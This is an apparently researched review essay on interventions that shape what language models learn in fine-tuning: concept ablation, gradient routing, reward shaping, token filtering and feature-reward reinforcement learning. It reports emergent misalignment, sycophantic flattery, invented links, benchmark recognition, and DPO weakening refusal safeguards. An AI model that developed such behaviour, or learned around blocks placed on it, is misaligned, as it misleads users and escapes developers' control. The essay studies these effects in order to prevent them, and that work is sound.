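A small example shows how the projection could fail. Suppose the later layers compute a score for pirate words as h₁ + 0.5h₂, where h₁ is the activation along the known pirate direction. The score is 0 and its target on the training text is 1. With a loss of ½(score − 1)², the gradient with respect to (h₁, h₂) is (−1, −0.5). If a training step moves the activations by −0.1 times the gradient, the score rises by 0.125. The projection removes the h₁ component, leaving (0, −0.5), so the same step moves only h₂ and the score rises by 0.025. Learning is five times slower, but it continues until h₂ alone produces the pirate words.

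### Evidence that models learn around a block

Goodfire's essay reports no experiment to support the claim. The nearest published evidence comes from other work at Goodfire. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, analysed a two-layer linear network with an unwanted input u. A fixed projection P removes the directions that encode u from the hidden activations, which also removes them from the gradient. If W_u is the set of hidden weights that read u, w the output weights and δ the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, then during training

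dW_u/dt = −Pw E[δu]

The old encoding of u does not change, but training creates a new one along Pw, the part of the output weights that the projection does not block. In a simulation, the correlation between u and the activation that the output layer uses rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

The factor E[δu] measures how closely the model's remaining error is related to the unwanted input u. A projection doesn't reduce this error, so the pressure to learn u persists. Preventative steering reduces the error from the start, which seems to be the best argument against blocking gradient updates.

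Fel and colleagues also saw re-encoding in an image model, DINOv2, which they trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Every landbird in the training set appeared in front of land and every waterbird in front of water. They added a penalty that made the classifier less sensitive to the background direction. The model became more accurate on birds in front of the wrong background, but its background direction moved away from the one they penalised. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from about 85% to 95%.

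Updating the projection that blocks an unwanted input can also cause problems. In a small simulated network, Fel and colleagues recomputed the projection at different intervals. With intervals of 20 steps or more, the unwanted input had time to return along directions that the network also used for legitimate inputs. The next projection removed both, and accuracy fell to about 50%, below the 65% possible without the unwanted input. With intervals of 10 steps or fewer, the network learned to store the unwanted input as a product with another feature. If both features are equally likely to be +1 or −1, their product is uncorrelated with either one, so a linear projection doesn't remove it. A later layer can then multiply the product by the second feature to recover the first. Accuracy stayed at about 80% after a new projection, close to the best possible with the unwanted input. The simulation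 used only one random seed.

These experiments used toy networks or an image model, and the image experiment used a penalty instead of a projection. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this more directly on a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researcher told the model that a speaker was either reckless or cautious, had it read the same responses in both cases, and used the differences in its activations to find a small set of persona directions. Projecting these directions out of the weight gradient during fine-tuning made almost no difference to the rate of misaligned answers (26.6% compared with 26.7%). Projecting them out of the activations lowered the rate from 27.7% to 0%, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data.

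In an analogous case, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built a steering direction into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. Even when the old behaviour largely returned, most of the edit was still in place, so the behaviour must have returned through other pathways.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes a concept from the activations during training. The developer first looks for directions that represent the unwanted concept. One way is to fine-tune the model normally, record how its activations have changed, and use principal component analysis to find the main directions of change. Another is to use the features of an SAE. A person decides which directions to remove. The developer then fine-tunes the original model again, replacing each activation h at the chosen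 layers with

h′ = h − Σᵢ (vᵢ · h)vᵢ

where the vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the unwanted directions. After training, the developer stops removing them. The hope is that the model has learned the task without relying on the concept, and will not start to rely on it when the directions are available again.

The main safety test was emergent misalignment from insecure code. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, the method reduced misalignment roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with directions from principal component analysis, and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. These results are for whole datasets, and the method removed the same directions on every example. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that the method hasn't been tested across a wide range of models and requires someone to interpret features for each new one.

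These results need not contradict Goodfire's claim, although the projection also blocks the gradient along the unwanted directions. The claim covers only concepts that a model needs to fit the data, and Goodfire's essay lists concept ablation fine-tuning among its inspirations. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, so it can still lower the loss when malice is removed. In the pirate texts, by contrast, every response contains pirate speech, and a model cannot predict those words well without learning to produce them somehow. Goodfire's claim is also about what happens "eventually", and a fine-tuning run may end before the model finds another route.

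### Separating the two effects

Removing a direction from the activations changes the input to later layers and stops the gradient from flowing back along that direction. The first effect can work like preventative steering. If a model's activations lie at −3 along an "evil" direction, setting this value to zero adds 3 units of evil during training, so the model has less of it to learn. If the activations start at +2, the same operation removes 2 units, and the model may have to learn more evil to fit the data.

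Anthropic proposed the first explanation for the method's success against evil and sycophancy in its own tests, since the starting model had negative values along those directions. Casademunt and colleagues then tested the two effects separately on Qwen and Mistral, with the directions from principal component analysis. For one direction v, and with sg(·) for an operation that keeps a value but blocks its gradient, the two variants are

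activations only: h′ = h − sg((v · h)v)

gradient only: h′ = h − (v · h)v + sg((v · h)v)

The first removes the direction from the activations but lets the gradient through. In the second, the two extra terms cancel during the forward pass, so the activations don't change, but the gradient loses its component along v.

In one of the two models, changing only the activations worked nearly as well as the full method. In the other, it did not reduce misalignment, but blocking only the gradient gave most of the full method's benefit. So concept ablation sometimes works the way preventative steering does and sometimes by blocking the gradient. Casademunt and colleagues do not know what determines which effect dominates.

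The second model shows that blocking gradients can work, which is hard to reconcile with the Qwen2.5-14B test, where projecting the weight gradient had no effect. The results may differ because the directions came from different sources. Casademunt and colleagues note that a gradient block needs the directions that fine-tuning will change, and they found theirs by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. The persona directions in the Qwen2.5-14B test came from a model that had not yet been fine-tuned. That test also blocked the gradient in the weights, whereas Casademunt and colleagues blocked it in the activations.

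Steering away from a trait during training is riskier. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from a misalignment direction. This raised the rate of misaligned answers to about 50%, from about 24% without steering. The result held for three random seeds, and steering along random directions did not increase misalignment. The goblin calculation predicts this. If training favours goblins by a factor of 4 and steering halves their odds, the model has to learn a factor of 8 to compensate. A model that started at 20% then mentions goblins 67% of the time once the steering stops, compared with 50% after ordinary training.

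Drake and Eberstadt suggest that removing a direction helps when the persona is a shortcut for learning something else, as with insecure code, and backfires when the persona is part of how the model solves the task. A developer would have to find out which case applies before relying on the method.

### Gradient routing

A different approach is to let the model learn the unwanted material, but only in a part of the network that the developer can later delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with a mask for each training example. If a is a layer's vector of activations and m the mask, the layer outputs

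m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ sg(a)

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The output equals a whatever the mask is, so the model runs as usual. On the way back, the gradient passes where m is 1 and stops where m is 0.

Take a network with one input x = 1, two hidden neurons with values u₁x and u₂x, and output w₁u₁x + w₂u₂x. Let u₁ = u₂ = 0.5 and w₁ = w₂ = 1, so the output is 1. A pirate example has a target of 3, and we want to confine it to the second neuron, so the mask is (0, 1). With squared-error loss and a learning rate of 0.1, one training step gives:

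| Training step | u₁ | u₂ | w₁ | w₂ | Output after deleting neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.77 |
| Masked activation gradients | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| Masked weight gradients | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.50 |

The mask keeps the example from changing u₁. But w₁ comes after the masked activations, so it still changes, and a little of the pirate example's effect remains after the deletion. The last row masks the gradients of the weights directly, which prevents this.

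In an early test, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter language model and sent the gradients for the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. Tokens such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension, although the researchers had not sent those tokens' gradients there. The researchers call this absorption. Once part of the network specialises in a topic, it helps to predict related text, so training does less to teach that topic to the rest of the network.

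Absorption matters when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories about forests and trees. Routing removed the knowledge better than leaving the labelled stories out of training when they labelled only some of those stories. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data they routed.

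They then routed the gradients from 20 virology words to chosen neurons in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. At first, deleting those neurons harmed the model more on general text than on virology text. After the model was briefly trained on general text to repair the damage and retrained on two virology examples, its loss was above the pre-deletion level by 0.182 on virology text and 0.032 on general text. In a simple grid game, they also separated two learned behaviours, walking to a diamond and walking to a ghost, using labels on only a small share of episodes.

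### Larger models and missing labels

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) masked weight gradients instead of activation gradients (last row of the table). They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved one attention head and 64 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only those parts. On some of the other articles, the researchers switched off the reserved parts so that the model learned to work without them.

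Deleting the reserved parts left the model worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles, when compared at the same loss on other topics. Filtering out biology articles leaves in the biology that appears in articles about medicine or chemistry. Retraining the model to its former level in biology took 350 steps, as many as when all related subjects had been filtered out. A model that had unlearned biology after training needed only 50. The method required about 5% more compute to reach the same performance on general topics.

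Shilov and colleagues also measured leakage, meaning how much of what a model learns from unlabelled data remains after deletion. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

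*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, on models of up to 5 billion parameters. Every layer has a small added module for each restricted subject. On text about a restricted subject, the shared weights and that subject's module both run. Training always updates the module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. A developer can then switch modules on for trusted users and off for everyone else.

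An 800-million-parameter model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When the researchers labelled all the data, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and so did using separate LoRA adapters. When they labelled only half the data, the modules worked clearly better. With a subject's module off, the model was on average only as good at that subject as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for both filtering and adapters.

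The modules performed similarly to filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. They measured loss rather than success at dangerous tasks, and they don't know whether later post-training would preserve the separation.

### A direction or a label

Concept ablation requires the concept's direction, while gradient routing requires labels on at least some of the examples. Finding a direction with principal component analysis requires a fine-tuned model that has already learned the unwanted behaviour, but doesn't require labels for the examples that caused it. Routing needs no direction because training puts the concept in a chosen part of the network, but the developer has to choose that part and the labels before training starts. Routing also works against gradient descent less than ablation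 does, because the chosen part is active on the examples assigned to it, so the model can fit them without learning the same thing elsewhere.

A direction has an advantage over routing when a text combines a wanted skill with an unwanted style, at least if training can lower the loss without that direction. If a developer labelled the whole pirate text for routing, the model would learn its arithmetic in the same parameters as its pirate speech, and deleting them would remove both. Masking individual tokens might help, since the developer could route "Arr" and "matey" but not "13". Cloud and colleagues did route individual tokens, but they and their successors removed subjects, languages and separate behaviours. They did not try to separate a style from a skill in the same text. Although each example can have its own mask, they measured results over whole categories of data, so the effect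 of routing one example remains untested.

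## Comparing the interventions on a real preference dataset

Researchers have mostly tested the methods described so far on small datasets built to cause one problem. A model usually learns many useful things from a developer's data, and an intervention is of little use if it removes those too. Bhalla and colleagues therefore compared several methods in full DPO runs on Dolci, the AllenAI dataset whose effects they had forecast. They tried steering, inoculation prompting, reward shaping (which changes the loss) and filtering (which changes the data).

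### Reward shaping

If the preference labels partly reward an unwanted concept, a developer can subtract that part of the reward. Let s(x, y) be a score for how strongly response y expresses the concept. It could be the activation of an SAE feature, the output of a probe or the projection onto a concept direction. Reward shaping replaces the reward r with

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λs(x, y)

where λ sets the strength. A negative λ rewards the concept instead.

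DPO has no explicit reward, so the correction goes into the loss, in the same place as the earlier term for a prompt or steering vector:

−log σ(βΔ_θ + λΔs)

Here Δs is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. DPO assumes that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻), so training fits the whole expression in brackets to r⁺ − r⁻. The model contributes only the βΔ_θ term, so training fits that term to r⁺ − r⁻ − λΔs, the difference in the corrected reward.

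Suppose we want a model to refuse more often, so s measures refusal and λ = −2. In one pair, the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses, with Δs = −1.5. When training starts, the push from this pair is proportional to σ(−3) ≈ 0.05, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. For a pair with the same responses but swapped labels, the push is proportional to σ(3) ≈ 0.95, about twenty times as large. Deleting the pair that favours compliance would remove its push but would not strengthen the push from the other pair.

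The gradient from a pair never changes direction, however large λ is. Reward shaping in DPO therefore works much like reweighting the pairs, and it can only use differences that the dataset already contains.

### Filtering tokens

The simplest kind of filtering removes whole examples. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead use a classifier to remove individual tokens. They developed the method to keep dangerous capabilities out of models during pre-training. They report that it gave a better trade-off than removing whole documents, became more effective in larger models and did not need perfect labels. One weakness is that the classifier looks for knowledge related to a dangerous capability, and some of that knowledge may not contribute to the capability.

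Token filtering suits the pirate text because a developer could drop only the pirate words and the model would still learn the sum. Reward shaping would weaken what the model learns from the whole response, including the sum.

### Planted traits

To test the methods on traits with a known source, Bhalla and colleagues planted five in Dolci: mentions of goblins, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and a reluctance to take sides. For each trait, they had a language model rewrite about 5% of the SFT responses to display that trait. They also replaced the responses in about 5% of the preference pairs, 13,680 in total, so that the chosen response had the trait and the rejected one did not.

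After training on the goblin data, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions. When asked to explain the disease sarcoidosis to a five-year-old, it described sneaky goblins making clumps in the lungs. The model trained with reward shaping during DPO mentioned clumps of cells instead.

Steering, inoculation prompting and reward shaping all reduced the planted traits substantially, though by different amounts. Token filtering was less reliable on every trait except the goblin habit. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to how widely a trait spreads through a response. Unlike the goblin habit, which depends on one word, a reluctance to take sides depends on how the whole answer is organised.

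For example, suppose a trait accounts for 6 nats of the difference in log-probability between two responses. If 5.4 of those nats come from two uses of "goblin", removing both words leaves only 0.6 for the model to learn from. If the 6 nats come equally from 60 words, removing six of them still leaves 5.4. The filter's threshold probably made this worse. Bhalla and colleagues chose it based on the highest-scoring token in each response, so words that showed the trait more weakly could stay in the data.

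The planted traits were also unusually easy to detect. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted responses and the separate examples that supplied the concept directions. On held-out prompts, the directions detected the traits with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of at least 0.96. A developer would seldom have such closely matched examples of a trait that arose by accident.

A direction that detects a trait well may still be bad at producing it. The direction for reluctance to take sides had an F1 of 0.97, but steering with it scored only 0.20 out of 2 on a combined measure of trait, relevance and fluency, compared with 1.58 for the overconfidence direction. Reward shaping should work for more traits than steering during training, because it needs a direction only to detect the trait, not to produce it.

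### Formatting

Formatting is a harder test because different kinds of formatting tend to appear together. DPO on Dolci makes Llama-3.1-8B use more bold text, emojis, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one of these at a time and measured all five by searching the model's answers for the relevant characters. They expressed the results as

recovery = (rate after DPO − rate with the intervention) / (rate after DPO − rate before DPO)

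If a model uses bold text in 20% of answers before DPO, 60% after ordinary DPO and 30% after DPO with an intervention, the intervention has removed 30 of the 40 percentage points that DPO added, so the recovery is 75%. A value above 100% means the intervention moved the rate past its pre-DPO level.

They combined the methods with several ways of detecting or producing each style, including difference-of-means directions, linear probes, attention probes (which also use earlier tokens) and SAE features. To filter whole examples, they searched the text for the formatting. For inoculation prompting, when either response in a pair used a style, they added a request to the prompt for that style and no other formatting. They included this request only in the prompts for the model being trained, not in those for the reference model.

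Token filtering and reward shaping brought formatting closest to its level before DPO, and did so most consistently. They generally preserved accuracy on OLMES, AllenAI's suite of capability benchmarks. Results depended heavily on the detector, perhaps because some detectors were much more accurate than others. The token-level F1 for em dashes was 0.41 for the difference-of-means direction, 0.93 for the linear probe and 1.00 for the attention probe.

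Nearly every method also reduced styles it did not target. Token filtering with a linear probe for one style reduced every style, so the probe was probably detecting formatting in general. Bhalla and colleagues had tried to make the probes more specific by including examples of one other style among the negative training examples, but this evidently was not enough.

Suppose a probe for bold text gives bold text a score of 1 and a table a score of 0.6. With λ = 2, reward shaping subtracts 2 from the reward for bold text and 1.2 from the reward for a table, so the model also learns to use fewer tables. Even with a perfect detector, reward shaping would have some effect on tables, because it changes how strongly the model learns from the whole preference pair, including any difference in tables.

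Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer wants. Token filtering and reward shaping performed best in the comparison that measured recovery in non-target styles. Such recovery is good for a developer who wants plainer answers in general, but bad for one who wants to remove emojis and keep tables.

SAE features affected the other styles less, but they also reduced the target style less. Bhalla and colleagues think both results occur because SAEs split concepts into narrow features. A narrow feature for bold text is less likely to respond to tables. But bold text in Markdown and LaTeX may have separate features, and the experiment used only one per style. Adding up all the features for a style might reduce it more, though they did not test this.

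### Safeguards

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to stop DPO from weakening safeguards in the same four models, three trained on Dolci and the largest on Tulu 3. For each model, they computed a refusal direction by subtracting the SFT model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. They scored each response by its highest projection onto this direction. They computed all the scores with the SFT model before DPO began, so the scores could not change during training.

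They used the scores in three ways. For filtering, they removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response showed the most refusal relative to the chosen one. For reward shaping, they added the difference in scores to the loss. For steering, they changed the activations on the chosen response in up to 10% of pairs. The comparison leaves out inoculation prompting, which had not helped consistently.

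In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of responses on safety tests that were harmful, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Steering on chosen responses | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 5.9 / 82.0 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 9.4 / 91.6 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
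| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100 | 11.6 / 99.6 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 17.9 / 98.4 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

Reward shaping gave the lowest rate of harmful responses in all four models. Every method kept accuracy on the capability benchmarks within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO. The results for the two smaller models are the best of several settings, so they look somewhat better than a developer should expect. But the 32-billion-parameter model had only one setting per method, and reward shaping still did best.

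Bhalla and colleagues conclude that only reward shaping came close to making models consistently refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The table supports the claim about harmful requests, but the claim about harmless ones is doubtful. After reward shaping, three of the four models answered fewer harmless requests than they had before DPO. After filtering, all four models answered more harmless requests than before DPO and gave fewer harmful responses, though the drop in harmful responses was very small for Llama 3.1 8B. A developer who cares about both might reasonably prefer filtering, or reward shaping with a smaller weight. Reward shaping has the advantage that developers can adjust the weight to trade one kind of error against the other.

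Steering on the chosen responses worked well in Llama 3.1 8B but hardly at all in the 70-billion-parameter model. The idea was to push the activations away from refusal during training, so that the model would have to learn a stronger tendency to refuse. But there is another way to compensate. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is

b + k(h + α)

where h is its activation along the refusal direction, α is the steering, k is how strongly the later layers respond to that direction, and b covers everything else. With b = 0, k = 1 and h = 2, the tendency is 2 without steering and −3 with α = −5. To get back to 2 under steering, the model could raise b to 5, which would give a tendency of 7 once the steering stopped. It could also lower k to 0 and raise b to 2. It would then ignore the refusal direction, and its tendency without steering would still be 2.

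Bhalla and colleagues found signs of this second kind of compensation. They steered the trained models along refusal directions at varying strengths and counted refusals on 200 held-out prompts. Steering towards compliance had less effect on models trained with steering on the chosen responses than on the other models. Recomputing the direction from the trained model restored only part of the effect, so a change in the refusal direction does not fully explain the loss. The other training methods mostly left the effect of steering unchanged.

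They then steered on the rejected responses instead. In the pairs that weaken safeguards, the rejected response is a refusal. If steering already makes that refusal unlikely, DPO trains the model less strongly to avoid it. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this lowered the rate of harmful responses to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% for steering on chosen responses at the same strength and share of pairs. The model still answered 98.8% of harmless requests.

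The main text describes this version as steering towards refusal, but the coefficient in the appendix is negative, which is defined there as steering away from refusal. Only steering away fits the explanation, because steering towards refusal would make the rejected response more likely and give DPO more to correct.

Reward shaping avoids the problem because it doesn't modify the activations. Training can meet the changed objective by adjusting any part of the network, and ignoring one particular direction doesn't help.

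### Behaviours tied to one kind of prompt

The four narrow behaviours that Bhalla and colleagues had forecast were much harder to prevent. They tried filters and reward shaping, with the same model and test prompts as before. These are the best results:

| Behaviour | Ordinary DPO | Best intervention | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links | 412 | 354 (filtering) | 15% |
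| Flattery on pseudo-physics, from 1 to 7 | 2.18 | 1.80 (reward shaping) | 44% |
| Recognition of benchmarks | 25% | 23% (reward shaping) | 12% |
| Odd fan fiction, from 1 to 7 | 3.87 | 3.83 (keyword filter) | 7% |

Only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. But a larger share of the increase in flattery disappeared, so significance is a poor guide here to which intervention worked best. The results for links may also be noisy. Reward shaping gave 429 links with the smallest weight, more than ordinary DPO, and 399 with the largest.

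Bhalla and colleagues searched the chosen responses for web addresses and removed the 9,732 matching pairs, 3.75% of the dataset. After training on the remaining pairs, the model still invented 354 links, compared with 37 before DPO. If the search caught nearly all the addresses, most of the increase came from pairs whose chosen response contained no link. Perhaps those pairs taught the model to give detailed, authoritative-looking answers, and it adds links to make its answers look that way.

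This fits Bhalla and colleagues' explanation that each behaviour combines several concepts. Flattery about physics, for example, involves both physics and praise, and pairs on other subjects can affect either one. Because their theory assumes that concepts are independent, it provides no good way to remove one combination without affecting the concepts in it.

The fan fiction is the clearest case. Removing the whole cluster left the score at 3.91, slightly above the score for ordinary DPO. Removing only the pairs that mentioned flatulence, 0.1% of the data, left it at 3.83. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned the genre from its SFT data, so any remaining preference pairs favouring fan fiction in general would have strengthened this kind too. If so, to reduce it, a developer would have to filter the SFT data as well or accept less fan fiction of every kind.

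Reward shaping may also have little effect on some behaviours because few preference pairs differ in them. On the general sycophancy tasks, which DPO had hardly affected, the model already scored highly before DPO. Reward shaping brought the score back to roughly that level, but larger shaping weights reduced accuracy without reducing sycophancy further. Bhalla and colleagues found few pairs in Dolci, outside the physics cluster, that clearly differed in sycophancy. If both responses flatter the user equally, Δs is zero and the shaping term has no effect.

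Goodfire says that fixing context-specific behaviour is one of its most urgent priorities. It expects the problem with links to need other methods, such as rewriting some of the data or using reinforcement learning to reduce hallucination.

### Strengthening a trait

Reward shaping can do more when the data contain a clear signal. Bhalla and colleagues used it to make Llama-3.1-8B more playful, with a direction built by the persona vector method. A judge compared the model's answers with those of the ordinary DPO model and rated the added playfulness from 0 to 4. The rating rose steadily with the weight, but average accuracy on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks fell. Accuracy was 43.1% after ordinary DPO, and it dropped by 0.3 points at a weight of 1, 1.4 at 4 and 10.7 at 32. At the highest weight, the score on a set of logic puzzles fell from 25.5% to almost zero.

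The ratings may be too generous, because the judge knew which answers came from the altered model. They also measure only how many signs of playfulness an answer contains, so an answer could score highly even if it made no sense. The judge therefore recorded coherence separately.

Restricting reward shaping to the relevant pairs avoided most of the loss in accuracy. To make the model's creative writing more poetic, the researchers used another language model to find about 6,400 pairs (2.4% of Dolci) whose chosen response was fiction, verse or a script, and applied the shaping term only to those pairs. Average accuracy stayed between 0.9 points below and 0.3 points above ordinary DPO, even when the shaping term had a weight of 64. One of these models gained 40 Elo points on a creative writing benchmark that ranks models by comparing their stories and poems. Its answers to other prompts were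 nearly the same as before.

So reward shaping can change behaviour on one kind of prompt, at least with thousands of suitable pairs. Bhalla and colleagues take this as evidence that the earlier failures came from sparse data rather than from the method. That seems plausible, but removing flattery is also a different task from making poems more poetic. Both require the developer to choose the right pairs, and removal also requires that the rest of the dataset not train the model to flatter.

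### Choosing a method

Filtering is a sensible first choice when the problem is concentrated in identifiable pairs. It leaves the training code unchanged, and it worked on safeguards in all four models. Token filtering makes more sense when the unwanted part of a response is a few words or symbols and the rest is worth learning. Reward shaping is better for a trait that is spread through whole responses or that the developer wants to strengthen. Developers should also measure related behaviours, since most of the formatting interventions changed styles that nobody had targeted.

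These recommendations rest on work by one company. Apart from the safeguards experiments, the tests used a single model with 8 billion parameters. Reward shaping gives every pair its own correction, and token filtering works within a single response, but Bhalla and colleagues measured only the effects of whole training runs. The results therefore don't show how well either method controls what a model learns from one example.

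| Method | What it needs | Where it worked | Where it failed or did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering examples | A way to identify the responsible pairs | Safeguards in all four models | Fan fiction and benchmark recognition; most invented links remained |
| Filtering tokens | A detector that works on single tokens | Goblins and formatting | Less reliable on diffuse traits; often removed other formatting too |
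| Reward shaping | A concept score for each response | Planted traits, formatting, safeguards, playful and poetic style | Little effect on links or general sycophancy; more refusals of harmless requests in three models |
| Steering | Access to activations and a direction that produces the trait | Planted traits; safeguards in Llama 3.1 8B, and in the 70B model when applied to rejected responses | Weak on safeguards in the 70B model when applied to chosen responses; made the refusal direction less effective |
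| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that asks for the trait | Planted traits | No consistent gain on safeguards |

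## Running measurement and intervention as a loop

Bhalla and colleagues chose each intervention on Dolci before DPO began and measured its effect after DPO ended. In a closed loop, they would use the measured effect to choose the next intervention. Researchers have run or proposed several such loops, which differ mainly in how much training takes place between measurements.

| Loop | What it measures | What it changes | How often | Status |
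|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between training runs | Actual behaviour against the forecast | The data or the objective | Once per run | Run for one or two passes |
| Feature rewards | A probe's score for each revised claim | The model's weights | Every training step | Run on a 12-billion-parameter model |
| Constitution-guided selection | Labelled parts of each gradient | The update itself | Every example | Proposed |
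| Online patterning | Susceptibilities | The weights of the examples | At intervals during a run | Proposed |
| Concept correction | The concepts behind an output | A concept's strength in the activations | Whenever an output needs correcting | Claimed by its developer for an 8-billion-parameter model |

### Between training runs

In the slowest loop, a developer forecasts what a model will learn from the data, edits the data or the objective, trains the model and compares its behaviour with the forecast. Any mismatch guides the next round of edits.

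Wang and colleagues ran this loop twice on their reward model. They traced the damage from the first reweighting to a small class of training pairs, then used that diagnosis to set the second, more detailed target.

| Model | RM-Bench accuracy | RewardBench 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| After the first target | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| After the second target | 68.6% | 73.1% |

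The second pass improved the score on RM-Bench, which had supplied the target, but further lowered the score on the other benchmark. It may have fitted the model more closely to RM-Bench without making it a better judge of answers. Both passes used susceptibilities measured around the original model. The researchers revised the target for the second pass but did not check whether the first reweighting had changed how the model responds to its data.

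Measuring every pair also let Wang and colleagues find 2,504 pairs whose chosen and rejected versions had identical susceptibilities. Truncation had cut these pairs off before the end of the prompt, so the two versions were the same. The team removed these pairs before computing any weights.

How much compute a pass takes depends on what the developer edits. Measurement for the reward model took about 2,000 GPU-hours, plus a training run for each target. The Dolci forecasts use only the SFT model's activations, so a developer who edits the preference pairs can reuse those activations and mainly needs another DPO run. But if the problem lies in the SFT data, as it may for the odd fan fiction, the developer has to retrain the SFT model, probably retrain the SAE as well, and process all the preference pairs again.

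A loop can also make an error worse. Suppose a behaviour is above its target by e, and the developer makes an edit that should remove a share c of the excess. If the edit has g times the expected effect, the new error is

e_new = (1 − cg)e

With c = 1 and g = 1, the error disappears. With c = 1 and g = 2, it changes sign but stays the same size, so repeated corrections could overshoot in alternating directions indefinitely. In *From Data to Behavior*, the actual rate of one behaviour was 2.7 times the forecast. If a developer underestimated the effect of an edit by that factor, a full correction would leave an error 1.7 times the original in the opposite direction. Smaller edits reduce the risk of overshooting but need more training runs.

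The developer should also decide in advance when to stop. It would be sensible to stop once every behaviour on a list is within an agreed range, measured on prompts not used to choose the edits, or when another pass changes the results by less than a new random seed does. In the reward model experiment, the first target changed overall RM-Bench accuracy by −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.4, which is indistinguishable from no change.

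Repeated passes make the second condition harder to judge. The original reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds. If a developer tried twenty equally good settings with one seed each, the best would score about 1.5 points above average by luck. The final test therefore needs a benchmark that the developer has not used to choose between settings.

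### Rewarding features during reinforcement learning

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) ran a much faster loop, called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), to reduce hallucination in long factual answers. Checking a claim usually takes a person or a language model with web search, which is too expensive for every claim in every sampled answer. They therefore trained probes to predict the result of the check from the model's activations.

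The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and the questions came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that call for detailed factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the claims in Gemma's answers and used web search to label each one as supported or hallucinated. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to find claims and another to estimate how likely each claim is to be hallucinated. They trained two more probes to predict Gemini's grades for revised claims, one for corrections and one for retractions.

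Training then repeats a cycle. Gemma answers a question, and the first two probes flag doubtful claims. In a separate context, a prompt asks Gemma to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim and to write a suitable revision. A frozen copy of the original model reads the revision, and the probe for that type of revision scores it from the copy's activations. The reward is

reward = probe score × legibility × relevance

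where the original model judges legibility and relevance. Reinforcement learning then makes revisions with high rewards more likely. Retracting a claim is easier to learn than correcting it, so the researchers also adjusted the reward to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio of about 60 to 40. They trained for 360 steps and kept the probes fixed throughout.

In one hand-picked example, the trained model writes that Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times, adds that it should check, and corrects the number to seven. The reward probes are good but not perfect. One successful correction scored 0.941 and one failed correction scored 0.003, but another failed correction scored 0.785.

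### What the 58% means

The main result is a 58% lower hallucination rate than the original model's, as graded by Gemini on held-out prompts. But this figure is for the trained model running together with the probes, writing 32 candidate revisions for each flagged claim. A majority vote decides between correcting and retracting, and the reward probe then picks the best revision of that kind. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

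| Source of the reduction | Share of the original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less in the first place | 10% |
| Revisions placed in the answer make later claims more accurate | 35% |
| Revisions correct or retract hallucinations, net of any they add | 13% |
| Hallucinations remaining | 42% |

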